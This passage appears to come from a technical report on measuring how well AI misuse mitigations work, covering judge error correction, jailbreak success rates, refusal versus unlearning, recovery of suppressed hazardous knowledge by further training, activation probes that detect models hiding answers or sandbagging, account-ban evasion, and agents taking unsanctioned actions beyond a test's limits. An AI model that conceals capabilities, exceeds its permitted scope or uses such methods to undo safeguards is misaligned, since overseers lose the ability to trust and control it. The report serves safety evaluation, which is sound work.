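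A judge's false positives most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that rely on many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of several judges with 6,642 human labels. One attack it tested, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes. In the paper's highlighted comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false positives and the lowest after.

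The paper concludes that judges are on average only slightly better than a coin flip. This result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already scored as harmful. That excluded the many plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly. The sample still shows how unreliable an apparent success can be, since by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. The text gives this share as 78%, but its statement that the least harmful ratings were the most common fits the counts.

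### Correcting the measured rates

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula at the start of this section can be solved for the true rate:

true ASR = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. In the running example, the correction turns the measured rates of 5.95% and 1.99% back into the true rates of 5% and 1%.

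The correction matters most when success rates are low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a judge with a true positive rate of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. With these error rates, the formula lowers a measured rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a measured rate of 20% almost unchanged. Strong mitigations lead to low success rates, so the group with the mitigation usually needs the larger correction.

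To estimate t and f, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also classified. Lee and colleagues assume that t and f are the same in this sample as in the test. This assumption fails if the mitigation changes the style of answers and all the labelled answers come from the unprotected system. The tester should therefore estimate the error rates separately with and without the mitigation. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly advise reporting them for each system and each type of attack.

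The labelled sample adds uncertainty of its own, which the confidence interval should include. Leaving out the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[m(1 − m) ÷ n + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀ + s² × t(1 − t) ÷ n₁] ÷ (t − f)²

Here m is the measured rate over n test answers, s is the corrected rate, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people have labelled. A strong mitigation makes s small, so the middle term usually dominates and most of the labelling effort should go into failures.

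In the running example with the mitigation, suppose f is 1% and people have labelled 200 failures. Even with unlimited test answers, the corrected rate is then 1% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. With 1,000 labelled failures, the margin is 0.6 points. If the rate without the mitigation is known to be exactly 5%, efficacy is then between about 68% and 92%. The corrected rate can also be negative by chance, and rounding it up to zero would give an efficacy of 100%, so the interval is essential then.

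When successes are this rare, human labels may be more useful for something other than correcting the judge's verdicts. A result by Lee and colleagues implies that, for a judge with no false negatives, correcting its verdicts with labels is more precise than labelling a random sample of test answers only if the judge's false positive rate is below the true success rate. In the running example with the mitigation, the two rates are equal, at about 1%, so correction is no more precise.

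People's time is better spent checking the apparent successes. In a test with 100 attempts at each of 200 requests and a judge with a 1% false positive rate, a perfect block produces about 200 apparent successes, all of them false. The leaky mitigation produces about 400, half of them real. People can tell the two mitigations apart by reading a few hundred answers, but not by analyzing the judge's verdicts alone.

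*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of being real, checking one finds no real success 80% of the time, while checking ten finds none only 11% of the time. The paper also multiplies success rates by the judge's precision, the share of apparent successes that are real. But precision falls as real successes become rarer. In the running example with a 1% false positive rate, it is 84% without the mitigation and 50% with it. Multiplying both success rates by 84% would leave the efficacy at 67%, while using each group's own precision gives the correct 80%.

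Checking only the answers that the judge counted as successes can't reveal any successes it missed, so people also have to read a random sample of the answers it counted as failures. If they read 300 of these and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the failures could still be real successes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among nearly 20,000 such answers, that is almost 200 real successes, about as many as the leaky mitigation allows in total.

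Testers can report the corrected figure alongside the original. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge that reports too many violations. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only violations that a program can verify, and a higher rate that includes the judge's uncorrected verdicts. It reports the corrected rate only to check how much the judge's errors matter, because the judge's error rates come from a small pilot audit. It calculates confidence intervals for the uncorrected rate by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. Tests with repeated attempts need the same precaution, because 100 attempts at one request provide less information about other requests than single attempts at 100 different ones.

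## Refusing or unable: finding out whether capability is gone

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, refusal training and unlearning can both reach the 80% efficacy of the running example and still differ in how much harm they allow later. After refusal training, the model can still produce the harmful answers, so an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get one. If unlearning has removed the knowledge, more attempts mostly produce wrong answers.

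Attackers who get a refusal know they have failed, whereas a novice may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong. It is therefore misleading to count a multiple-choice question as solved if any of several attempts is right. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten attempts on 94% of questions, but the attacker cannot tell which answers are right.

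Some attackers can change the model's weights, because the developer has published them or sells further training as a service. Further training can undo refusals and bring back knowledge that unlearning has hidden but not removed. If the knowledge has been removed, the attacker has to train the model on material that contains it. The table shows what a tester should expect in each case.

| | Refusal | Knowledge hidden | Knowledge removed |
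|---|---|---|---|
| Many more attempts | Some succeed | Few succeed | Few succeed |
| Same model without refusals | Answers as good as before | Poor answers | Poor answers |
| Slight further training | Good answers return | Good answers return | No more gain than in a model that never saw the data |
| Internal activations | Correct answer detectable | Depends on how the method hides it | Correct answer not detectable |

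### How often a model complies and how harmful its answers are

The simplest test needs only the system's outputs. In FUSE, the framework by Jin and colleagues, expected harm is the compliance rate c times the average severity s of the compliant answers. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for the system without and with the mitigation:

efficacy = 1 − (c₁ × s₁) ÷ (c₀ × s₀)

A simple program first sorts the answers into refusals, empty replies and compliant answers. A judge model then scores only the compliant ones, giving up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of carrying out the instructions, availability of the resources, and how far the answer goes beyond public sources.

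Across the twelve commercial models, compliance ranged from 77% to 100%, while average severity ranged only from 69.3 to 78.0. The ranking by expected harm therefore depended mostly on how often a model answered. Its rank correlation was −0.92 with the share of withheld answers and −0.16 with severity. Models that were more resistant in long adversarial conversations did not clearly write milder answers (correlation 0.33, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.78).

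In each of the three model families with several releases, the latest model's answers were more severe than the earliest model's, by about 3 points for GPT and DeepSeek and 9 for Claude. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't measure the effect of any one mitigation. But they give no sign that developers have made the answers themselves less useful to an attacker.

A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined a hazardous request in 20 characters in the first round, then supplied a complete laboratory protocol in the fifth.

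The severity scores are better for ranking answers than for calculating percentages. Three experts rescored 50 answers and, on average, scored them 18.4 points lower than the judge did. The gap was largest for the answers the experts considered mildest, so the judge's scores would make a mitigation that turns severe answers into mild ones look less effective than the experts' scores would.

### When only mild requests get an answer

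The average severity of a system's answers can fall even when the answers it still gives are unchanged. Suppose a test contains 50 mild requests, whose answers each have a severity of 30, and 50 serious requests, whose answers each have a severity of 90. Without a mitigation, the system answers all of them. With refusal training, it refuses five of the mild requests and 45 of the serious ones. With unlearning instead, it still answers every request, but each answer is 70% less harmful.

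| 100 requests | No mitigation | Refusal training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild requests answered | 50, severity 30 | 45, severity 30 | 50, severity 9 |
| Serious requests answered | 50, severity 90 | 5, severity 90 | 50, severity 27 |
| Compliance rate | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Average severity of answers | 60 | 36 | 18 |
| Expected harm per request | 60 | 18 | 18 |

The efficacy of 70% is correct for both mitigations. After refusal training, the model can still do everything it could before, but a tester who looks only at severity would conclude that the training made it 40% less capable, because average severity fell from 60 to 36.

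The remedy is to compare the same requests. Let S be the average severity without the mitigation over all requests, and S′ the average without the mitigation over only those requests that the protected system still answers. If T is the average severity of the protected system's answers, the fall in severity splits into two parts:

S − T = (S − S′) + (S′ − T)

S − S′ is the part of the fall due to the selection of requests, and S′ − T is the part due to weaker answers. For refusal training, S′ is 36, so selection accounts for the whole fall of 24 points. For unlearning, S′ is 60, so weaker answers account for the whole fall of 42 points.

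This comparison covers only requests that the protected system answers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 154 of the 200 questions in the FUSE test, with an average severity of 75.7. The other 46 answers could each have scored anywhere from 0 to 100, so the average over all 200 could be anywhere from 58 to 81. The extremes are unlikely, but if the missing answers averaged 50, the overall average would be 69.8, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 69.6. We can't tell from these scores which of the twelve models is the most capable, because their average severities differ by less than 9 points.

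Choosing the questions involves a similar trade-off. Jin and colleagues measure severity on a separate set of direct questions, because when a model resists nearly every adversarial conversation, too few succeed to score. This provides enough answers, but every model complied with at least 77% of the direct questions, so the answers may show little about what a model would write in response to requests it nearly always refuses.

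The tester should give the protected and unprotected systems identical prompts, including any jailbreak, even though the unprotected system doesn't need one. A jailbreak can make the answer worse. For example, the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested often produced only a translation of the request. If the tester uses a jailbreak on the protected system but asks the unprotected one directly, damage from the jailbreak will look like lost capability.

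### Testing a version that does not refuse

A version of the model without refusals can provide the answers missing from the comparison. The developer may already have a "helpful-only" model of the kind described earlier. To isolate the effect of unlearning, the tester needs two such versions, one with unlearning and one without. If both answer the serious requests equally well, unlearning has not removed any capability that these requests test.

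Knowledge questions are an easier test to run, but their scores can also fail to distinguish refusal from ignorance. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply to a multiple-choice question as wrong, so a filter that silently blocks the question would lower the model's knowledge score. Testers should therefore report wrong answers, refusals and empty replies separately.

Experiments in *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) show how little a model's refusals can reveal about what it knows. They used representation misdirection, an unlearning method that trains a model to produce altered internal activations (the numbers it computes) when it processes hazardous text. The method usually pushes these activations in a random direction, but the researchers chose directions linked to concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

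They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024 that became a standard test for unlearning. For Llama-3-8B, pushing activations in a random direction lowered the share of correct answers on biology and cybersecurity from 58.7% to 34.0%. Pushing them towards refusal had a similar effect, lowering it to 31.8%. But the second version also refused 100% of harmless instructions in a separate test, compared with 3.8% for the original model. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.8% to 62.5%, so it had kept its general knowledge despite refusing everything in conversation.

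Training can also reduce a model's hazardous knowledge while making it much more willing to comply with harmful requests. When Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to remove the refusal component from its activations on hazardous text, its score on the hazardous questions fell from 58.7% to 38.4%, and its refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Expected harm could therefore have risen, and a tester who measured only knowledge would have missed the loss of refusals. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which does not show whether the answers were useful. They also built these versions to study side effects, not as mitigations for real use.

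Further training to stop a model from refusing can distort the comparison. It may restore hidden knowledge, so the tester overestimates what users can get from the deployed system. It may also damage the model's general abilities, making the deployed system look less capable than it is. The tester can check for damage by giving the same training to a version without unlearning and measuring its general knowledge before and after.

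Broad knowledge tests can also miss a loss limited to hazardous knowledge. Of the 3,773 knowledge questions in the FUSE test, 304 concern specific hazards, while the rest cover the science behind them. If unlearning lowered a model's score on those 304 from 75% to the 25% expected from guessing and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by only four percentage points. Testers should report the score on the hazardous questions separately.

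### Recovery by further training

Researchers test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it by trying to recover it. Dang and colleagues tried this on several versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model that originally answered 63.9% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. One version, unlearned with a random direction, answered 26.8% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After a little further training, it answered 59.0% correctly.

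These scores understate how much the efficacy changed, because they include lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, the share it knows is:

known share = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

By this formula, the known share fell from 51.9% to 2.4% with unlearning and rose back to 45.3% with further training. The efficacy, measured as the reduction in known answers, was therefore 95% for someone who could only ask the model questions and 13% for someone who could train it. The comparison shows how much efficacy can depend on the attacker's access, although knowing answers in a test is not the same as causing harm.

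The outcome also depends on the recovery method. The table gives the share of correct answers for four versions of Zephyr-7B, each named after the direction used in its unlearning. Before unlearning, the model scored 63.9% on the hazardous questions and 58.4% on general knowledge.

| Zephyr-7B | Random | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, after unlearning | 26.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 26.2% |
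| With an optimised prompt | 30.1% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 41.4% |
| After slight further training | 59.0% | 25.3% | 29.1% | 44.8% |
| After an edit to the model's internals | 62.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| General knowledge, after unlearning | 55.9% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| After slight further training | 57.5% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |

Further training did not raise the truthfulness version's hazardous score, but it lowered the score on general knowledge from 54.9% to 47.4%, so it may have damaged the model instead of testing it properly. The edit to the model's internals then restored the hazardous score to 62.8%. A failed recovery attempt is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is gone, especially if the attempt also harmed unrelated abilities. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge without erasing it.

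The successful edit relied on a comparison with the original model. This is not a realistic attack, because an attacker who has the original does not need to recover anything, but it is still an informative test. An edit this simple could hardly supply the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the model.

### Restoring knowledge or teaching it again

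A rise in the score after further training can have another explanation, which is that the training taught the model something new. To rule this out, the tester should give the same training to a model that never saw the hazardous data:

restored knowledge = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the model that never saw the data

Suppose the unlearned model improves from 27% to 45%, and the model that never saw the data improves from 27% to 40%. Of the unlearned model's 18-point gain, 13 points would be new learning and 5 would be evidence of hidden knowledge.

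Dang and colleagues did not include such a model, but one of their results serves a similar purpose. When they trained the random-direction version slightly further on cybersecurity texts, its score on the biology questions rose from 26.8% to 58.1%. Those texts can hardly have taught it biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

The model that never saw the data also plays a central part in the dispute over the word "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, put the strict definition mentioned earlier into precise terms. They call unlearning exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained from scratch without the data in question. They compare distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. For approximate unlearning, the two only need to be close:

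distance(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ tolerance

The distance can be between the models' weights or between their behaviour, but the reference is always the retrained model. By this standard, a low score on hazardous questions is weak evidence of unlearning, because a retrained model might still answer some of them from general knowledge. A model that refuses or fails every question could therefore be further from the reference than one that gets some right. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP as a test of suppressed capability, not of unlearning. They also criticise papers that use TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, without the retrained model it was designed to include. Such papers count a failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting, so methods that only block the output score well.

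The strict definition is useful for settling claims about deleted data, but it does not measure safety. If other texts contain the same hazardous knowledge, a retrained model will still have it, and a method that exactly matches that model would prevent no harm. A method that makes the model much worse at hazardous tasks than the retrained one would fail the definition but might still prevent a great deal of harm. For measuring efficacy, the retrained model is most useful as a control in recovery tests.

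Testers rarely have a version of the model that was trained without the hazardous texts, because training a large model again from scratch is too expensive, as Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. A developer who filters those texts out before training already has such a model, provided the filter catches everything relevant. Filtering is then the mitigation being tested, and a control model trained on the unfiltered data shows what the removed texts would have added. However, a filtered model may still work out dangerous details from permitted science or use documents that an attacker supplies.

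How much recovery matters depends on who can attempt it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish suppressing a model's outputs, weakening its internal representations, and true forgetting, which they define by the same comparison with a retrained model. They consider true forgetting the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, but find that none of the three families of methods they review achieves it.

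That requirement makes sense for published weights, since anyone can train them further. It is stricter than necessary when the weights stay secret and users can reach the model only through prompts. In experiments on Zephyr-7B, even a prompt optimised with full access to the model's internals raised the random-direction version's score only from 26.8% to 30.1%. But a similar prompt raised the refusal version's score to 41.4%, so the tester has to check each mitigation separately.

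### Reading knowledge from internal activations

A tester with access to the model can also look for knowledge in its activations without changing any weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger physical reaction to the true one. The tester gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the activations at the end of each option.

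The method first uses questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each, it takes the activations for the correct option and subtracts the average for the wrong ones. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction w. For a new question with activations x₁ to x₄, the method calculates:

score of option j = x_j · w

The highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises as correct, whatever answer it gives. Dingeto reports how often this option is correct, both for questions the model could answer to begin with and for those it could not. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

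| Model | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models instructed to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Answers correctly only with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Trained with circuit breakers | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| After unlearning by representation misdirection | 0.39 | 0.35 |

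Circuit-breaker training disrupts a model's processing of forbidden topics. A model trained this way gave wrong answers, but its activations still indicated the right ones 90% of the time. An evaluator who saw only its answers could have concluded that it lacked the knowledge. After unlearning, by contrast, reading the activations worked little better on questions the model could once answer than on questions it never could.

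There is also some evidence that the model uses this direction when it answers. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The unlearning result does not show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training might. In one of the study's models, Zephyr-7B, representation misdirection lowered recognition of biology answers from 0.91 to 0.46. Dang and colleagues used a closely related method on the same model, then recovered most of its score with slight further training.

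The two findings are compatible because representation misdirection alters the activations that the test measures. The test would fail to find the answer whether the knowledge is gone or is still there but the activations are scrambled. Recognition well above the level for unknown questions is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but low recognition only suggests that users cannot get it through prompts.

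Low recognition can also mean that the model never had the knowledge, so the tester needs a reading from before unlearning. The test is unreliable for a model that someone has trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained such a model, and its recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, although it still answered 71% of questions correctly when the trigger was present.

The result for a single question is also less certain than the averages suggest. To decide whether a wrong answer hides knowledge, Dingeto compares the score of the recognised option with that of the option the model chose. For a random pair of wrong answers, one hiding knowledge and one not, this comparison ranks the two correctly 72% of the time for the model with the trigger and 89% for the one with the password. This is accurate enough to estimate how often a model conceals knowledge across many questions, but not to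 prove that it did so on a particular question.

Unlearning can also affect subjects that the developer meant to keep. In one run, Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity knowledge. Recognition fell to 0.34 for cybersecurity, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. A tester who measured only biology might mistake the drop for a partly successful attempt to remove biological knowledge.

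Peleg and colleagues propose a test that does not need a list of possible answers. They take questions about a subject such as Harry Potter, remove the identifying names, and measure how this changes the model's activations. The changes should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, the changes scattered less for Harry Potter than for the invented authors in TOFU, whom no model could know. The separation looks larger than it would in practice, because the researchers picked the layer in each model where it was greatest.

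They then tested, on three models and five unlearning methods, whether scattering predicts how hard knowledge is to recover. Across about 45 runs, more scattering went with less recovery when the attacker put helpful examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of −0.51. This moderate correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. For other attacks, different measures of the activations were better predictors, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. The same reading could therefore mean that knowledge is well protected against one attack and exposed to another, so testers still have to try the attacks that matter for their system.

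## Counting attempts: deterred users and agents that start less harm

Warnings, identity checks and account bans can prevent harm without changing the model's answers. Someone who expects a refusal may not ask, and a banned user may not open another account. Training can also lead an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, to start fewer harmful actions on its own. All of these mitigations reduce the number of harmful attempts, the first term in the product for expected harm.

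Tests with a fixed number of attempts don't measure this reduction. Logs of real use reflect it, but a success rate calculated from them can move in the opposite direction from total harm.

### Deterring casual users

Suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful attempt a month. Of these, 900 are casual users who succeed 2% of the time, and 100 are skilled users who succeed 20% of the time. The developer adds a warning that deters 90% of the casual users and none of the skilled ones.

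| Per month | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by casual users | 900 | 90 |
| Attempts by skilled users | 100 | 100 |
| Successes by casual users | 18 | 1.8 |
| Successes by skilled users | 20 | 20 |
| Total successes | 38 | 21.8 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.8% | 11.5% |

The warning prevents 43% of the successes, but the success rate per attempt triples because most of the remaining attempts come from skilled users. Efficacy calculated from that rate would be −202%, as if the warning had tripled the harm. Efficacy calculated from the number of attempts, which falls by 81%, would overstate the reduction in harm.

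If all successes are equally severe, the true effect is:

share of harm prevented = share of attempts deterred × (success rate of the deterred attempts ÷ average success rate)

Here that is 81% × (2% ÷ 3.8%), or 43%. A ban that removed 90% of the skilled users and no casual ones would reduce attempts by only 9% but successes by 47%. Nobody can observe how often the deterred attempts would have succeeded, so the developer has to estimate it from the same people's earlier attempts or from similar users.

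Many mitigations deter people and also make the remaining attempts less likely to succeed. If the warning came with refusal training that cut every user's chance of success by 80%, successes would fall from 38 a month to about 4.4, an 89% reduction in harm. But the success rate per attempt would fall only from 3.8% to 2.3%, which looks like an efficacy of 40%, half the reduction in each user's chance of success and less than half the reduction in harm.

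### Choosing a denominator

Each denominator answers a different question, and each has its own way of misleading.

| Successes per | Question it answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | How well does the system resist someone who tries? | A change in who tries |
| Query | How much harm comes with a given amount of use? | Growth in harmless use |
| User | How many people get harmful help? | People with several accounts |
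| Task | How often does an agent cause harm when given work? | A change in the length or difficulty of tasks |
| Month | How much harm does the service cause? | Growth in the number of users |

The rate per query depends on the amount of harmless traffic as well as the amount of harm, although it is convenient to calculate because developers know their total traffic. If harmless traffic doubles while the number of successes stays at 38 a month, the rate halves without any mitigation. A ban can make the rate fall by less than the harm does, because it also removes the banned users' harmless queries.

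For deterrence, the total per month is usually the most direct measure, provided the developer can estimate what it would have been without the mitigation. A rate per user also works if the denominator includes everyone who had access when the mitigation began. A rate based only on users who are still trying has the same flaw as the rate per attempt.

Forecasting the number of attempts is harder than forecasting their success rate. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each term in a model of cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the probabilities of success. Part of the difference is inevitable because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, cannot exceed 100%.

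### Attempts that logs miss

Developers have to recognise an attempt before they can count it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message may seem harmless on its own, while a pattern across several conversations suggests something more worrying. If a user splits one harmful request into five innocent-looking questions, a program that checks each message separately may record no attempts, or five instead of one if it flags every question.

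Counting accounts is also a poor substitute for counting people. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had admitted that the perpetrator of a mass shooting in British Columbia had used a second account to get around a ban. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police had named her. Until then, she would have appeared in its records as a banned user whose attempts had ended.

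Organised groups can do this on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. This averages about 670 exchanges per account, but more than five million per company. Anthropic explained that a new account replaces each banned one, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). If each account lasts 30 days and takes an hour to replace, bans reduce such a network's activity by about 0.1%, regardless of how many accounts the developer closes.

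Changes in detection can hide the effect of a mitigation or create a false one. Suppose attempts fall from 1,000 to 600 a month while better software raises the detection rate from 30% to 60%. Logged attempts then rise from 300 to 360. Now suppose attempts fall only from 1,000 to 800, but users become more discreet and the detection rate drops from 50% to 25%. Logged attempts then fall from 500 to 200, a drop of 60%, when the actual drop is 20%. To correct for this, the developer needs to know the detection rate in both periods, which it can estimate, for example, by having people check a random sample of all traffic.

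### What ban figures show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the following six months (August 2025 update). The number then rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 update and 11.4 million in the July 2026 update.

| Anthropic | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
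|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The nearly eightfold rise in the latest period could mean more abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement or more replacement accounts. The categories have also changed. In the first two updates, Anthropic mentions only violations of its usage policy, but the later ones also cover the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. A ban for living in an unsupported country may prevent no harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of active accounts or blocked requests, so readers can't calculate a rate from these figures. The higher share of successful appeals suggests that more of the bans may have been mistakes, although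 only about 3% of banned users appealed.

Reports of child sexual abuse material have the same limitation. Anthropic sent the US clearing house for such reports 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Over that time, the company added classifiers to its original method of comparing uploads with known material. Classifiers for previously unknown material accounted for 2,018 of the 2026 reports, so at least some of the increase came from broader detection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months of 2026. We can't conclude that one service had more abuse than the other without knowing how many people used each and how much of the abuse each company detected.

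### Real conversations before and after model updates

Outsiders can use published conversations to study attempts and answers together. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyses six collections with more than two million conversations in total. It measures how complex users' messages were, for instance by length, vocabulary and predictability, and finds that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations.

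Creo and colleagues studied change over time using WildChat, a collection of nearly a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex as before, but the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The change measured −0.217 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, a random answer from after the change would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. They attribute the improvement to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 around that time.

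That explanation is plausible, but an update may change many things at once, and no group of users kept the old model for comparison. The people using the service may also have changed. Stable complexity doesn't rule this out, because half as many people could be making the same kind of attempts.

The definition of a jailbreak causes further problems. Creo and colleagues used an automated toxicity score, and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model were rated toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user was. An insult followed by a polite answer therefore counts as a failed jailbreak, while a polite request for help with a weapon can count as a normal conversation even if the model complies.

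By this definition, about 5% of all conversations were jailbreaks, and a third of those succeeded. But for most of the analysis, the researchers aimed to draw equal numbers of successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations from each collection. This makes the three types easier to compare, but it removes the information about how common each one is, which is needed to study deterrence.

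A developer could do better by giving the mitigation to a random half of its users and comparing the total number of successes in the two halves. The count should cover everyone in each half, including those who stop trying, and treat accounts that seem to belong to the same person as one user. The comparison would capture both deterrence and lower success rates. It would still miss people who hide the link between their accounts or switch to another company's system.

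### Unsanctioned actions by agents

An agent can attempt something harmful even when its user wants nothing harmful, so it is natural to count harmful attempts per task, or per run of a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in a test that ended in July 2026, using seven models with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

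| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 0.40 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 0.06 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 0.16 | 10 (8%) |

Readers could take the average of 0.16 actions per run to mean that 16% of runs included an unsanctioned action, but only 8% did. A mitigation can also change the two figures by different amounts. Stopping every run after its first unsanctioned action would have cut the number of actions from 19 to 10, or by 47%, but left the share of affected runs at 8%. The published counts also allow for one Mythos run to have contained as many as nine of the actions. If it did, preventing that run would also have cut the number of actions by 47%, but the number of affected runs only from ten to nine.

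The number of harmful actions is a closer measure of harm when each action can harm a different person, but the share of runs with any harmful action is more useful when a single one would mean shutting the system down and investigating.

Neither figure is precise. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected runs would be about 5% to 14%. They were not fully independent, because some agents found and used what others had left online, so the real uncertainty is larger. A tester would need about 550 independent runs with each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a mitigation that halves the share from 8% to 4%. The figures also describe models with their filters off, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the public versions would do this.

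### Actions that the environment blocks

An agent may try to do something forbidden and fail. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calls an action that takes effect outside the agent's permitted scope an escape, and splits its probability at each step in two:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Training mostly affects a, while access controls mostly affect b. Halving either one halves e, but the agent starts less harm only when a falls.

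Attempts can far outnumber completed actions. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but completed one in only 3 runs. Counting only completed actions would give a rate of 12% instead of 92%, yet the same agent could do far more damage in a less secure environment. Only 23 of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke reviewed even partly distinguished blocked attempts from completed ones.

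An agent needs to be tested on the same tasks with and without a mitigation, because the choice of tasks also affects the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. In an OpenAI test in which agents set up an unauthorised message board, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If rates of unsanctioned behaviour differed this much in general, halving the share of unsolvable tasks in a test would lower the rate per task by about 45% with no change to the agent.

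### Runs that end in other ways

An attacker who keeps trying stops only on success or on giving up, but an agent's run can also end because the work is done. Bouke treats these endings as competing outcomes. At each step, the agent may complete the task (with probability s), stop safely, for example by asking a person for help (g), or escape (e). Otherwise it continues until it reaches a limit of K steps. If the probabilities are constant and h = s + g + e, the share of runs that end in an escape is:

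(e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the run ends in any of the three ways within K steps, and e ÷ h is the share of those endings that are escapes. Suppose at each step an agent has a 5% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of finishing, and it never stops safely. The next table compares three changes to this agent.

| Change | e | s | g | Escapes within 10 steps | Efficacy | Efficacy with no step limit |
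|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0% | 26.8% | | |
| Fewer escapes per step | 1% | 10% | 0% | 6.3% | 77% | 73% |
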